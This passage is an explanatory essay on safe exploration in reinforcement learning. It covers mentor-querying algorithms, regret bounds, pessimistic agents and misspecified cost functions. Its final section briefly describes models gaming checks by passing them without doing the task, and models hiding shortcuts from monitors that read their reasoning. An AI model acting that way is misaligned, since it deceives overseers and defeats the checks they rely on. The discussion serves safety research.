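A penalty of a million for entering the trap makes the mistake worse in both environments but gives the agent no reason to prefer either action. Banning the trap also fails to guide the agent, because no first action avoids it in both environments. A Bayes-adaptive planner could have a reason to prefer one action if its prior favoured one environment, but that prior would be outside help.

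The problem is worse for agents that are certain to become optimal eventually in every environment a computer could simulate. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study such agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent of this kind has to keep trying everything, because any option it gave up on might lead to something better in one of those environments. Unless the true environment offers near-maximal rewards forever, the agent eventually causes every event that it remains able to cause.

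One such event is the agent's own destruction. With probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose many of its powers before it could no longer destroy itself. Neither outcome counts against the agent's optimality, which depends only on how well it does compared with other policies from its present position, and in a trap every policy does equally badly.

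### Asking a mentor

In Kosoy's example, the agent only needs to ask a mentor once. The mentor, who knows the environment, takes action $a$, and the agent copies it from then on. In a larger environment, the agent can't ask about everything, so it needs to know when to ask.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this problem. At each of $T$ steps, the agent sees an input $x_t$, which describes its situation, and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who then shows it what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The probability of getting through the whole run is therefore the product of the payoffs. The agent's regret is the amount by which its own probability falls short of the mentor's on the same inputs:

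$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice we can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

Plaut and colleagues require this regret, the total excess risk, to tend to zero. Ordinary online learning, where an agent improves over a long series of decisions, requires only that the average loss per step tend to zero. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps does well by that standard. But if each mistake carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the agent has only a 0.6% chance of getting through the run without one.

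The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. They assume what they call local generalization:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

In words, if the agent is in situation $x$ and uses the advice it received in situation $x'$, its chance of surviving the step changes by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. If $L$ is 0.01 per centimetre, using advice about a ledge 2 cm wider lowers that chance by at most 0.02. This resembles the smoothness assumption behind SafeMDP, but the agent doesn't have to know $L$.

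### Why rare questions are not enough

These assumptions still don't guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions an agent asks its mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, the worst-case regret tends to 1. For any such agent, there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof uses inputs drawn evenly from the numbers between 0 and 1, such as the width of a ledge in metres. It divides this range into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is slightly dangerous in the middle and safe at the ends, so the dangerous action can differ from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The learner therefore learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one.

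Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with $L=1$. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of getting through the run is roughly 1 in 77,000.

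The proof uses more sections than the agent can ask about, but far fewer than there are steps. With a million sections, one per step, local generalization would keep the danger in such narrow sections so small that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least 61%.

### When asking works

The mentor in this construction follows no pattern from one section to the next. To rule out such mentors, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if catastrophes were impossible. For example, the mentor might cross every ledge wider than some fixed width, which the agent doesn't know. (Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the class can reproduce.)

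Their algorithm then goes through these steps for each input:

1. It picks one of the candidate policies at random, favouring those that have agreed with the mentor so far, and looks up the action this policy recommends.
2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor anyway and uses the answer to update its opinion of every candidate.
3. It finds the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the recommended action. If that situation is too different from the present one, it asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action.

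The first two steps limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor. The last one limits the damage from each disagreement, since the mentor has approved the same action in a similar situation. Together they make both total regret and the share of time steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question tend to zero as $T$ grows.

A longer run can carry a smaller total risk because the agent is given the run's length in advance and sets a stricter standard for what counts as similar when the run is longer. It then makes more queries in total, though on a smaller share of steps.

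Progress can be very slow when a situation takes many numbers to describe. With $n$ numbers and $T$ steps, the regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, and the share of steps on which the learner asks a question shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. The table shows these values for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing a situation | Excess risk of catastrophe | Steps with a question |
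|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten numbers, halving the excess risk takes about two million times as many steps.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is, because matching a reckless mentor's record is easy and does not make the system safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the system.

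### The objective makes no difference

Plaut and colleagues proved the same bound for the product of survival chances and for the plain sum of payoffs, using the same algorithm. The agent never sees the payoffs, so it behaves identically whether someone later adds or multiplies them.

The result also applies when catastrophes are penalised. If a catastrophe carries a penalty of $C$, the agent's expected penalty exceeds the mentor's by exactly $C\,R_T$, which tends to zero for any fixed $C$. The improvement over ordinary online learning therefore comes from the mentor and from local generalization. A designer who prefers to minimise expected penalty can do so without weakening the result, but still has to provide the mentor.

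### Mistakes that change what happens next

The 2024 comparison judges the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so an agent that has reached a bad state is compared with a mentor who starts from that state. This leaves out the harm of getting there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) includes it by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting point. In one example, the first action leads either to "Heaven", which earns 1 per step forever, or to "Hell", which earns nothing. An agent that picks Hell while the mentor picks Heaven has a regret of $T-1$.

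Even by this standard, and with infinitely many states and no resets, they found an algorithm whose average regret and the rate at which it asks questions both tend to zero. Their proof builds the algorithm in three stages. It starts with any good algorithm for ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after every step, and has it learn from only a random sample of steps. It then adds the rule about asking in unfamiliar situations, which gives an agent that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense.

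The last stage leaves the algorithm unchanged. The guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, including ones the agent's designers did not consider. Any move towards states that the mentor would be less likely to reach can therefore count as a "catastrophe". An agent that avoids all such catastrophes must visit much the same states as the mentor, so it earns much the same reward. The regret in the full problem is at most $T+1$ times the regret in the catastrophe problem.

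Plaut and colleagues say that the 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to know which class of policies includes the mentor's, observe its situation completely, and measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major open problem. With many dimensions, the algorithm also still asks the mentor for help on a large share of steps.

The choice of distance measure also matters. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray look nearly identical, but if the risk of cancer jumped just above 3 mm, advice about the smaller spot would be dangerous for the larger one. A suitable measure would have to place the two far apart.

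### Beliefs instead of distances

An agent can also decide when to ask for help by tracking which environments are still possible. Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never take an action that does lasting damage, and must have at least a small probability of taking the best action.

The agent picks its policy by Thompson sampling and draws a new one at regular intervals. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor choose and learns from the choice.

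This agent can become much better than its advisor. It approaches the best possible performance even if the advisor picks the best action only one time in a hundred and otherwise chooses harmless but useless ones. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will match its mentor.

However, the guarantee requires a finite list of hypotheses and weakens as the list grows. The worst-case bound on the agent's average loss per step falls in inverse proportion to the fourth root of its planning horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, but rises with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With 1,000 hypotheses, and ignoring the other factors, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about $10^{18}$ steps.

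*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of world-models and replaces the average over them with a worst case. The agent ranks the models by the probability it assigns them and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models. It asks the mentor when the mentor might do considerably better, or when every option could lead to zero reward for ever. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking tends to zero.

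Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event $E$ that a computer could recognise within set limits on time and memory, the probability that the agent ever causes it first, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true model. To see where $c_E$ comes from, imagine a model that agrees with the truth in every respect until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward for ever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no observation can favour one model over the other, so the agent's belief in the false model stays at a fixed fraction $c_E$ of its belief in the true one. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the false model always remains among those the agent considers, and causing $E$ always looks like the worst thing it could do.

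For a catastrophe with $c_E=0.001$ and an initial belief of 0.01 in the truth, limiting the risk to 1% requires $\beta=0.9999999$. The designer doesn't have to define the catastrophe or penalise it. But the argument applies equally to welcome events, so the agent also avoids causing improvements that the mentor has never demonstrated. It can still get better at familiar things. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one yields twice the reward, the agent learns to favour that one. In general, though, computing the agent's beliefs is intractable.

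### When the cost function is wrong

Penalties and constraints both depend on someone having listed the right harms, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem addresses this weakness. Suppose the detour round the original ledge runs through a bed of seedlings that the designer forgot to mention. With either a penalty of 1,000 for a fall or a risk budget of zero for falls, the robot takes the detour and tramples the seedlings on every trip. With neither, it would have crossed the ledge, so being stricter about falls has made the forgotten harm worse.

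A mentor can help here, because they walk round the seedlings even if no one has set a penalty for trampling them. The results of Plaut and colleagues hold for all suitable payoff functions at once, including ones in which trampling seedlings lowers the payoff. But a mentor who has also forgotten the seedlings passes on the same mistake.

Evan Hubinger raised a related problem in 2019 by distinguishing capability exploration, in which an agent finds out how to achieve its goal, from objective exploration, in which it finds out whether it has the right goal. Hubinger's example is an agent that was supposed to reach the end of a maze but has learned to look for a green arrow. Exploring a larger maze makes it better at finding the arrow, but it has no reason to try both the arrow and the end of the maze to see which one its designers wanted. In Hubinger's view, much of the research on safe exploration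 restrains capability exploration and doesn't address objective exploration.

A commenter argued that the second kind needs no separate theory. If the agent is uncertain about its objective and has a sensible prior over the possible objectives, it can calculate the value of finding out more in the usual way.

The seedlings show how this works. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that trampling them costs the designer 40, and otherwise it costs nothing. Walking through them takes 10 steps and has an expected cost of $10+0.2\times 40=18$. Going round them takes 13 steps. Asking the designer first takes one step and gives

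$$1+0.8\times 10+0.2\times 13=11.6$$

so the robot asks. A robot that is certain the seedlings don't matter expects to pay 10 and never asks. The calculation is the same as for inspecting a cracked ledge, with one important difference. A robot that misjudges the ledge may at least find out by falling, whereas it can trample seedlings for years without learning anything unless someone tells it.

Hubinger agreed with the reply in principle but doubted that it was enough, because it is unclear what the prior over objectives should be, how to train an agent that has one, or how to check that the training worked. I think the reply is right in theory, but it still depends on finding a good prior over objectives, just as Bayes-adaptive planning depends on a good prior over the dangers of the environment.

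A cost function can also measure the wrong thing. A model rewarded for passing a check may learn to pass it without doing the task, as the safety startup Gray Swan points out in a benchmark covered by TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Penalizing cheating helps only as far as the designer can detect it.

Suppose a designer penalises a language model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut. The penalty falls to zero whether the model gives up shortcuts or only stops mentioning them. According to Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against the monitors that read such reasoning, so that they remain useful. A constraint has the same problem. If the designer limited shortcuts but counted only the ones the model mentioned, the model could appear to stay within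 the limit while taking as many as before.
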